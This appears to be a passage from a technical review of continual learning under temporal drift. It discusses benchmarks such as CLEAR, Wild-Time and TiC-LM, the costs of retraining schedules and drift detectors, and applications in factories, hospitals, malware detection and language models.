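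*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates change across "space", where a model moves between different domains, from change over "time", where it stays in one domain while the data drift. Equal accuracy on all domains is the natural goal for change across space, since a system that has to recognise both clip art and photographs will keep receiving both. Equal accuracy on old and new data needs justification when the change is over time, because some of the old kinds of data will not recur.

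### Photographs in order of upload

Most test sequences cannot measure accuracy on future data, because their domains have no dates. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) introduced CLOC, a benchmark of 39 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014, in which the classifier must identify which of 712 regions each photograph comes from. The model classifies each photograph before training on it, so the running average of its accuracy, called *online accuracy*, measures how well it classifies new data. In the original experiments, learning new data conflicted with retaining old data, and the largest replay buffer was not always the best.

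A model can achieve high online accuracy by repeating its latest answer, because a traveller may upload twenty pictures of one city in a row. The original benchmark filtered out some of these short-term correlations, but *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that later work mostly scored the unfiltered stream. The paper nearly doubled the previous best average accuracy, both with frozen pretrained features and with a network trained from scratch. Ordinary training on shuffled photographs reaches only 10 to 20% on held-out photographs, so quick adaptation to the latest uploads may explain much of a high online score.

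CLEAR uses the same Flickr collection but has only eleven classes. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, chose ten subjects whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, cameras and cosplay, and added a background class. They sorted 7.8 million images into eleven periods by upload date. For ten of the periods, they used CLIP to find candidates and paid at least three people to check each image, which left 300 labelled images per class and period. Their main measure, *next-domain accuracy*, is

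$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} A(t, t+1),$$

the average accuracy on each period of a model trained only up to the period before. The table sets it beside average accuracy on earlier periods, in per cent. The earlier-period figures come from models that trained on 70% of each period's images, because the rest served as test data.

| Method | From scratch: next period | From scratch: earlier periods | Frozen features: next period | Frozen features: earlier periods |
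|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 77.2 | 75.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 77.1 | 76.5 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.8 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Experience replay | 78.1 | 79.3 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| A-GEM | 77.4 | 75.9 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| Training only on a buffer spread evenly over all periods | 71.6 | 70.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 |

Sequential fine-tuning forgot almost nothing. Its accuracy on earlier periods was no lower than its accuracy on a period just after training on it, which was 75.5% for a network trained from scratch. Learning without forgetting and experience replay still beat it by about four points on earlier periods and by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the next period, so protecting the past also helped a little with the future. With frozen features, the gain on the next period shrank to at most 0.3 points. Those features were learned from 700,000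 unlabelled images of the earliest period, and using them instead of training a network from scratch raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points.

The evenly spread buffer did worst, even on past periods, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a small buffer should favour recent images. The evenly spread buffer may have done worse partly because the network trained on fewer different images, roughly three periods' worth over the whole stream compared with ten for fine-tuning. The buffer holds one period's worth of images, and by the tenth period it admits only about a tenth of the new ones.

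A model that was never updated also lost accuracy over time. A classifier trained on the first period's frozen features correctly classified 90% of that period's images and 82% of the tenth's.

### Six tasks from five dated collections

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) used several kinds of data, training on everything before a split date and testing on everything after it. The tasks were to classify American high-school portraits by gender (training before 1970), satellite images by land use (62 classes, training up to 2015), and news headlines and research preprint titles by topic. Two further tasks used hospital records to predict whether a patient died in hospital and whether a patient returned within 15 days. The table shows average accuracy on the later data in per cent, except for mortality, where it shows the area under the ROC curve (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect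 ranking).

| Task | Sequential fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Synaptic intelligence | A-GEM | Joint training on all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 82.0 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Satellite images | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 62.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Hospital mortality | 63.4 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| Headlines | 69.6 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
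| Preprint titles | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 45.9 |

The three methods for reducing forgetting did no better than plain fine-tuning overall. They stayed within a point of it on satellite images, headlines and preprint titles, and fell below it on portraits and mortality. The only sizeable gain was 4.2 points, for elastic weight consolidation on readmission, where joint training's result had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three random seeds.

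Joint training, which uses all the past data together, made a much larger difference. It raised scores by nearly ten points on satellite images and mortality, although the test data contained nothing from the past, but lowered them by more than four points on preprint titles. Yao and colleagues attribute the cases where fine-tuning did well to gradual change, which suits a model biased towards the latest years. None of the methods was close to solving the problem, because joint training scored between 4 points (satellite images) and 18 points (portraits) lower on later data than on held-out data from the training years.

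### Court decisions before and during a war

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial court decisions from 2008 to 2026 and trained classifiers to predict from the stated facts whether the court granted a claim, dismissed it or granted it in part. The decisions are divided into three periods: before 2014, from the annexation of Crimea to 2021, and the full-scale invasion. The table shows the F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, of XLM-R Base, a general multilingual language model, after training on one period alone.

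| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on the newest decisions was the best on every period, including those it had not trained on. Such a case has no break-even point, since A leads on both new and old inputs. Ovcharov then trained general models on the periods in order. Their scores rose by 1.8 to 6.2 points on the oldest decisions and by 16.5 to 19.0 on the newest. Training in reverse order lowered scores on the newest decisions by 12.2 to 14.3 points.

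Ovcharov's explanation is that new statutes add to the old ones and rarely replace them, so recent decisions still contain the older law. That fits CLEAR, where pictures of cameras came to include smartphones but still included ordinary cameras. The explanation may not hold generally, even for law. Versions of the same model pretrained on legal texts forgot in both directions, and a much simpler classifier based on word counts scored 69 to 87 on decisions from its own training period, higher than any of the language models. Each of the sequential results also rests on only one or two random seeds.

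### The case for forgetting and the case against

Old data can harm a model if they contain cues that no longer hold. Yao and colleagues mention the phrase "neural network attack", which once indicated a computer security paper and later became more common in machine learning. A model trained on all the years together learns an average of the two meanings, which may be why joint training did worse than fine-tuning on preprint titles. Under concept change, where the correct label for an input changes, replaying the old label trains the model on an error.

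But sometimes only part of what a model has learned goes out of date. In one set-up from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, some labels change between stages and others stay the same, so a good model has to drop some of what it learned and keep the rest. A forgetting score based on the original labels would count correct updates as forgetting. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) proposes a training method for cases where only some old data stays useful, in which examples lose influence as they age, at rates that can differ between examples.

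The strongest reason to remember is that old conditions return. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (2025) studied forecasts of temperature, air pollution and wind speed. A model updated only on the newest data beat one that was never updated, but its errors on earlier periods grew, and they grew more for the more volatile quantities. This is forecasting rather than classification, but weather illustrates the problem well, because a model that loses what it learned about winter while adapting to summer will have to learn winter again.

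Rare but dangerous inputs are another reason to remember the past, though the benchmarks are poorly suited to testing it. If an old and dangerous kind of input makes up 1% of future data, a model that gets every one wrong loses only one point of average accuracy, about the size of the differences between methods on CLEAR. Yao and colleagues also report each model's worst period, which helps guard against bad years but not against rare, serious mistakes. The evidence that plain fine-tuning is good enough for the future therefore concerns typical inputs, and the case for remembering dangerous ones rests mainly on the arithmetic of $k$ above.

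### Retraining on a schedule

Even if only the future matters, someone has to decide how often to update. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$C = eN\Big(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one retraining, $e$ the cost of a wrong answer, $N$ the number of inputs per period, $R$ the number of retrainings and $\text{err}_t$ the error rate in period $t$ of the model then in use. The ratio $\alpha$ expresses the price of retraining as a number of errors.

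Suppose retraining costs \$500, a wrong answer costs \$1 and the model classifies 10,000 inputs a month, so that $\alpha = 0.05$. If the error rate rises by one percentage point each month after retraining, the avoidable cost depends on the retraining schedule as follows.

| Retraining every | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining plus extra errors, per month | \$500 | \$300 | \$267 | \$275 | \$333 | \$592 |

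Retraining every three months is best. With a steady rise of $d$ per period, the best interval is about $\sqrt{2\alpha/d}$, so if retraining costs four times as much, it should happen half as often.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule never has more than $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where $L$ is the largest possible difference in error rate between two consecutive models on the same data. In the example, this bound allows nine retrainings a year, more than twice the right number, so it is mainly useful for ruling out retraining when it falls below one. Real drift isn't steady, and their method forecasts the error rates of current and future models from the few past models a company is likely to have, and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets, two of them synthetic.

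### Retraining when the data change

The usual alternative to a schedule is a drift detector, which triggers retraining when new data look different. Regol and colleagues point out that such detectors don't account for the cost of retraining, so they recommend it far too often when it is expensive. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of staying out of date. If those costs are \$500 and \$5,000, the threshold is 10%. The cost of retraining should include the risk of new errors, such as missing malware that the old model caught, which Ghiani and colleagues counted.

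A detector that monitors only the inputs can also miss a concept change. In the packed-program example, half of the programs were packed before and after the concept change, so such a detector would not respond, even though the old rule's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. It would respond to the covariate shift, although the old rule was still the best available. Detectors that monitor the model's errors avoid both mistakes, but they need labels soon after the inputs arrive, and malware analysts seldom get labels that quickly.

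Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested input-based detectors on 23,190 Android apps from the five largest families in a collection of dated apps. They sorted each family's apps by time and split them into batches of 50. A classifier learned to tell two families apart, using 30 apps from the current batch of the changing family and a fixed set from the other. They compared training one model once, training a new model for every batch, and training a new model only when a detector found drift. The results below are for a small neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families, with each detector at a middle setting.

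| Strategy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | 82.5% | all |
| Retrain at every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Retrain when the share of outliers changes (one-class SVM) | 94.9% | over 65% |
| Retrain when the cluster structure changes | 94.8% | over 58% |
| Retrain when a statistical test finds two batches different (MMD) | 93.8% | over 69% |

Using the outlier detector instead of retraining at every batch lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and avoided about two thirds of the retrainings. By the cost formula, the detector is better than both retraining at every batch and never retraining when $\alpha$ is between about 0.03 and 0.35, meaning that one retraining counts as much as errors on 3 to 35% of a batch. Below that range it is best to retrain at every batch, and above it, never to retrain. The outlier detector was also much faster than the other detectors.

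These figures are probably optimistic. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test apps, which they acknowledge gives an upper limit rather than a realistic result, and chose the detector settings from results on the same data. They tested each retrained model on apps from the batch it had just trained on, so it never had to classify future data straight away. The other family's 20 test apps were the same in every batch, so half of each test did not drift. If the model trained only once got all of those right, it recognised only 65% of the changing family. The task was also to separate two malware families, which is easier to set up than separating malware from benign software but less useful. Each new model trained on a few dozen apps, and the study did not test the retrained models on earlier batches, so it offers no evidence on what they forgot.

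### Computing time and storage

Retraining can mean several things, and the amount of data to process grows at different rates for each. The table shows this amount in months' worth of data, assuming that every month brings the same amount and every update takes one pass.

| Strategy | First year | First three years |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on everything, monthly | 78 | 666 |
| Retrain from scratch on everything, every third month | 30 | 234 |
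| Retrain on the latest three months, monthly | 33 | 105 |
| Continue from the old model on the newest month | 12 | 36 |

If drift occurs four times a year, retraining each time it is detected takes about as much compute as the second row, plus the compute for the detector. Training from scratch usually takes more passes than continuing to train an existing model, so the real gaps are wider.

Joint training on all past data sometimes improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. It raised the average accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' malware detector by about three points, and two of the Wild-Time tasks gained nearly ten. Training on a recent window is a compromise, but it discards all older data, and starting from scratch on each window also discards what the previous model learned. On CLEAR, Lin and colleagues found that continuing from the previous model always beat training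 from scratch on each period.

None of these totals includes storage, which costs far less than training. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) therefore argues for storing everything and limiting computation instead. Under such a limit, elaborate methods get fewer training steps because each step takes more computation. On landmark photographs in order of upload, Prabhu and colleagues found that simple replay from a full archive averaged 35.7%, against 26.4% for a distillation method. The final gap shrank from 11.4 points under the tightest budget to 3.9 with ten times as much computation. Ghunaim (2023), in *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, also found that no method considered could compete with a simple baseline once the evaluation accounted for computation.

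Retraining only the last layer on a good backbone takes less compute. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, this beat full training of a network with weaker pretraining by 8.1 points on average.

Computing time is the main limit for large image models and fast streams, but not for a malware detector that reads a few thousand numbers per program. Such a detector takes little computing time to train, but the analysts who label its data are expensive. Regol and colleagues include the experts who clean the data and deploy the model in the cost of retraining, which makes $\alpha$ larger than it would be if only electricity counted. Deletion rules can also force a company to use the most expensive strategy. Verwimp and colleagues note that, until there are reliable ways to edit a trained model, a ruling to remove someone's data may be enforceable only by retraining from scratch without it.

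## Do the findings hold in factories, hospitals and language models?

Retraining from scratch on all past data is the most dependable protection against forgetting, but factory machines generate more readings than a factory can easily keep, privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping old scans, and training a language model is very expensive. The three settings also differ in how often old conditions return and whether old answers stay correct, so a method that does well on image benchmarks may work in one and not in another.

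### Machine faults

Factories use classifiers to tell from sensor readings whether a part is healthy or damaged. The classes stay the same across domains, which are operating conditions such as a particular load and speed. Sen, Husom and colleagues (2023) split readings from computer-controlled machining at Bosch into five periods. A model trained on old data had an F1 score of 0.891 on the first period but 0.025 to 0.489 on the others. Nobody had updated the model, so the low scores came from a failure to fit new conditions, not from forgetting.

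The factory uses the classifier's output to decide whether to service a machine. If a breakdown costs \$20,000 and a service costs \$1,000, servicing pays whenever the probability of a breakdown is above 5%. A model that has forgotten what damage looks like at low speed will underestimate that probability, and the factory will skip services it needed. Average accuracy does not reflect the fact that one missed breakdown costs as much as 20 unnecessary services.

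If the control system records the load, speed and product, the problem is task-incremental, and the developer can train one model per setting. But each new setting then needs its own labelled examples of damage, which are scarce if machines rarely break.

Abeywickrama, Gong and colleagues (2026) study the case where old conditions keep returning and nothing identifies the current one, in *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They freeze a large network pretrained on time series, together with a classification layer trained on the first condition. When conditions changed, the features became much less useful in some regions but stayed almost as useful in others. A single correction fitted to the new condition and applied to every input made the model worse on the first condition.

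Their method, PACT, therefore corrects the features region by region:

1. It divides the first condition's features into regions by clustering, and keeps these regions fixed.
2. For each new condition, it learns a small correction $\Delta$ in each region from a few labelled examples, then freezes it.
3. In each region, a small network called a *gate* estimates which condition an input came from.
4. The classification layer receives the features $z$ plus the corrections, weighted by the gate's probabilities $\pi_d$ for conditions $1$ to $t$:

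$$\hat z = z + \sum_{d=1}^{t}\pi_d\,\Delta_d(z).$$

The first condition has no correction, so if the gate is certain that an input belongs there, the answer is exactly the original model's.

The two-weight model shows what happens when the gate is wrong. After domain A, the weights are $(0.1, 0.3)$ and the output for B's malicious program $(1, -1)$ is $-0.2$ instead of 1. PACT would move the program and leave the weights unchanged. The smallest linear correction that gives an output of 1 moves the program to $(2.2, 2.6)$. Applied in full to A's program $(1, 3)$, the same correction lowers the output from 1 to $-0.2$, as sequential fine-tuning did. If the gate gives the correction a weight of $\pi$, A's output is $1 - 1.2\pi$, so the label stays right as long as $\pi$ is below 0.83. If A and B had fallen into different regions, B's correction would not have been applied to A's program.

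On a public dataset of bearing faults with four operating conditions and three classes, PACT kept an average F1 above 0.95 with labels for 5% of each new condition's training data. Abeywickrama and colleagues compared PACT with, among others, the unchanged model, a fine-tuned last layer, elastic weight consolidation, learning without forgetting, and DER++ with a buffer the same size in bytes as the features PACT stores. PACT had the best average F1 on the bearing dataset and on three human-activity datasets, with forgetting below 0.05.

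PACT discards the raw signals and class labels but still stores the features of the first condition's data and of the labelled examples, because it retrains the gates at every update. It also assumes that the right label for a given input never changes. If a factory starts to reject scratches that it used to accept, a method that preserves old answers will wrongly keep accepting them. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in factory images, lists changes in quality standards and inspection hardware among the things that public datasets leave out.

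*InCLAD* also finds that results depend on both the detector and the structure of the task sequence. The choice of replay data affects results too. In *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025), replaying data from only three past domains gave the lowest average accuracy, 78.2%. With eight, the model still forgot one of the domains in the last round of training.

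### Rebuilding old data from the weights

Researchers at Bosch have tried to recover old training data from the trained model itself. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use a theoretical result about networks without bias terms or dropout. Long training drives the weights $\theta$ of such a network towards a point where they are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example:

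$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output. Their method, ReCL, starts from random noise with fixed labels. It adjusts the noise, and the coefficients $\lambda_i$, until the sum on the right matches the saved weights, and then adds the resulting examples to the new training data.

In the two-weight model, the gradient of the output is the input. After domain A the weights are $(0.1, 0.3)$, which is $0.1 \times (1, 3)$, so A's program must lie on the line through the origin and $(1, 3)$. Only $(1, 3)$ on that line gives the target output of 1, so we can recover the program exactly. After domain B the weights are $(0.7, -0.3)$, which equals $0.1 \times (1, 3) + 0.6 \times (1, -1)$. Many other pairs of programs would give the same sum.

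Larger problems have the same ambiguity. One digit pair of Split MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 784 pixels each, or 9.4 million pixel values to recover, while the network described earlier has 475,000 weights. ReCL rebuilds as many examples as the original training set had, so on data of this size the weights alone could not determine them all.

In the 2024 experiments, adding ReCL improved six methods, including experience replay, elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The tests covered class-incremental and domain-incremental learning. In a later version subtitled *Evidence From Manufacturing*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) added a public industrial dataset, sensor features from high-volume precision machining at Bosch, and a stream of machine data. They report large gains in all of these. For a factory,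 the most useful comparison would be between ReCL and a small buffer of real readings, which is simpler and does not depend on the type of network.

Janetzky and colleagues give three reasons why factories often cannot store old data: volume, governance and the limits of their systems. ReCL helps with volume, but it is doubtful that it satisfies governance rules, because a model from which someone can rebuild the old data still contains that data in some form. The technique comes from research on attacks that extract training data, and the better it works, the weaker the company's claim to have deleted the data.

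### Scans and patients

In a hospital, a domain may be a scanner, a site or a group of patients, while the diagnoses stay the same. Privacy is the usual reason for not storing old scans. Verma and colleagues also mention the practical reason that medical data are often kept on dedicated servers, which makes it hard to shuffle several datasets together for training.

Their 2023 study compared twelve methods that keep no old data, including weight penalties, distillation, generative replay and a network that grows. It tested them on retinal scans, colon cancer tissue slides and, as a reference, CIFAR-10 photographs. Each dataset arrived in three stages. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

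| Dataset | Best method without old data | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, 4 classes | 62.0 (replay of generated features) | 90.8 | 28.8 |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 66.8 (network that grows) | 89.3 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | 64.7 (replay of generated features) | 88.0 | 23.3 |

The gaps on medical images were about as large as on ordinary photographs, so these results give no reason to think that benchmarks are too pessimistic for hospitals. But the experiments are class-incremental, which makes forgetting worse. Verma and colleagues chose that setting because they consider it the most clinically relevant. Their second stage of retinal scans contained only one disease, whereas a new scanner would produce scans of both healthy and diseased eyes.

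The distinction between domain-incremental and class-incremental learning is less clear in a small clinic, which may see no case of a rare disease for months. Training only on its scans from that period would lower the probability the model assigns to that disease, as in class-incremental learning, although the list of diagnoses has not changed. Stages of unequal size are also realistic. The retinal sequence began with about 88,000 images and ended with about 8,600.

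Accuracy per image can also overstate how much a medical study has established. Several scans of one patient look alike, and a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong. If each patient contributes $m$ images whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The retinal test set has 1,000 images. If they came from 250 patients with four images each, and the correlation within patients were 0.5, the effective sample size would fall by a factor of 2.5, to 400 unrelated images. Sharing patients between the training and test sets would be worse, because the classifier could score well by recognising eyes it had already seen.

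Abeywickrama and colleagues tested PACT on a sleep dataset that treats each person as a domain. The classifier sorts recordings into five sleep stages and learns from nine people in turn, with labels for 5% of each new person's training data. This was the only one of their five benchmarks on which they did not report that PACT beat the other methods. People probably differ from one another in more ways than a bearing does at two speeds, so a small correction to frozen features may not be enough.

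The hospital records in Wild-Time are closer to a real domain-incremental problem, since the prediction tasks stay the same while the patients change over the years. Joint training on the old records improved predictions of deaths but not of readmissions. Whether discarding old records makes a hospital's predictions much worse therefore depends on what it wants to predict, even within the same set of patients.

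### Language models trained month by month

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its vocabulary stays fixed while the text changes with time and subject, so continued training resembles domain-incremental learning with tens of thousands of classes. The usual measure is *perplexity*,

$$\exp\!\Big(\text{average of } -\log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{preceding text})\Big),$$

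which is lower for better models.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, built the largest test of this kind from 114 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a public archive, released between May 2013 and July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on each later snapshot in order, with an equal number of tokens from each. They compared this with training a new model from scratch about every two years on all the snapshots so far, which took seven models in total.

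The table shows results for a total of 440 billion tokens. Each figure is the logarithm of the model's perplexity minus that of a reference model trained on all months at once. A figure of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher than the reference, and negative figures are better. "Older", "current" and "future" refer to the test month relative to the model's latest training month.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
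|---|---|---|---|
| New month only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half of each month's tokens | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half replay, with a learning rate that shrinks over the months | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

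Training on the new month alone caused clear forgetting, and only replay removed it. Using half of each month's training tokens for replay, with a shrinking learning rate, matched periodic retraining on old months and beat it on current and future ones. It also used 2.6 times fewer tokens than the seven retrained models together. The comparison was uneven, though, because the continually trained model had seen 440 billion tokens by the end and the last retrained model only 220 billion. When both had 220 billion tokens, the same replay method did worse than retraining on old months, by 0.028.

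Joint training gives every month an equal share of the training text, but this works badly in a long sequence. By the last month, less than 1% of the text is new, about 26 million tokens out of 2.9 billion, and the model falls behind on current text. Forgetting was slightly worse in models with 1 billion parameters than in those with 3 billion, as one would expect if smaller models have less room for old and new knowledge together.

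Compared with training on the new month only, half replay does 0.018 worse on the current month and 0.075 better on older ones. The break-even formula then gives $q^* = 0.018/(0.018 + 0.075)$, or 19%. As a rough guide, half replay is the better choice if at least a fifth of the text that the model will have to predict resembles older months.

That calculation covers the web as a whole. Li and colleagues also tested the same models on particular subjects, using StackExchange answers and the manuals of two software libraries, NumPy (released in 1995) and PyTorch (2016). The figures below are again differences from the reference, first for older months and then for the current month.

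| Test text | New month only | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.048 / 0.030 | 0.000 / −0.008 |
| NumPy manual | 0.054 / 0.070 | 0.029 / 0.038 |
| Programming questions (StackOverflow) | 0.017 / 0.045 | 0.027 / 0.065 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.020 / −0.002 | 0.020 / 0.032 |

No row has a break-even point. Replay was better on both old and current text about mathematics and NumPy, and worse on both for PyTorch and general programming. Li and colleagues explain that the early snapshots contain most of the useful text on slow-moving subjects, while replaying web pages from before PyTorch existed only takes training time away from pages that mention it. The replay share a developer chooses for the whole model therefore affects which subjects it handles well.

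On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the differences were small. The model trained only on the first snapshot scored 48.5%, and the monthly updates raised its score to 49.6% without replay and 50.1% with half replay. The last of the retrained models scored 50.6%.

### When the old answer becomes wrong

The comparison with domain-incremental learning fails when a fact changes. The correct continuation of "The prime minister is" can differ from one year to another, which is concept change, so no single answer is right for all the months. A test on old months counts the outdated name as correct.

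Li and colleagues used successive versions of Wikipedia to test changed and unchanged passages separately, scoring only proper nouns. On unchanged passages, equal-share replay roughly halved the loss on older versions, from 0.026 to 0.014. On changed passages, it made almost no difference to the older versions (0.018 and 0.019) and was worse on the current one, at 0.038 instead of 0.026. These results are consistent with replay preserving outdated facts, but the smaller share of new text could also explain them, and the differences are only about 1% of perplexity.

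Forgetting also did less harm on Wikipedia than on the web in general. A model's score on a given month's version often peaked years after it had trained on that month, even without replay. Pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the model trains on the same facts repeatedly. The results were similar for the Ukrainian court decisions, where new documents repeat much of the old law.

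Li and colleagues suggest that future work could address this by adding a date to each training document, which puts the domain label into the input. "2015: the prime minister is" and "2024: the prime minister is" are then different inputs with one right answer each, so they no longer conflict, provided that users' questions also include a date.

Fine-tuning a model for a specialist use raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trains language models to manage computing resources from written instructions. It criticises the usual tests of such training, in which every stage brings a new task with new instructions, because they "cannot separate retention from recognition". A classifier can identify the task from the wording and send the input to that task's adapter, so no earlier learning has to survive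 later training.

The paper therefore uses two sequences. The first adds a new family of instructions at each of eight stages. The second repeats the same instructions while prices, capacities and workloads change, so the right response changes too. Only the second resembles domain-incremental learning. Even there, the labels conflict only if the model's input leaves out the new prices, because otherwise the same request at a new price is a new input.

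### How this compares with the image benchmarks

Like the image results of Oh and colleagues, the bearing experiments support freezing the backbone and training a separate small part for each domain. The remaining forgetting in PACT came from the gate. But a gate that separates bearings at two speeds may be less able to separate consecutive months of text, which are much more alike.

Replay protected language models best, as it did on the domain-incremental versions of Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, but the two methods that use no old data ranked in the opposite order. Learning without forgetting had beaten elastic weight consolidation on both image sequences. On web text, it matched unprotected training to three decimals, while elastic weight consolidation closed about a third of the gap to periodic retraining on older months but lost some performance on the current month. Li and colleagues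 tuned their methods only on the first ten months, when there was little to forget, which may have favoured a distillation penalty too weak to have any effect. This way of tuning is realistic, since a developer cannot test settings on future data.

Benchmarks and real applications differ most clearly in the value of old data. On DomainNet or Rotated MNIST, remembering earlier domains better always counts in a method's favour, because a line drawing of a bicycle never goes out of date. In real applications, old data can become wrong, as when software is superseded or a factory replaces a quality standard. Replay made the language models worse at PyTorch, even on its older manuals, which could not have happened on a benchmark with permanent labels and equally useful domains.
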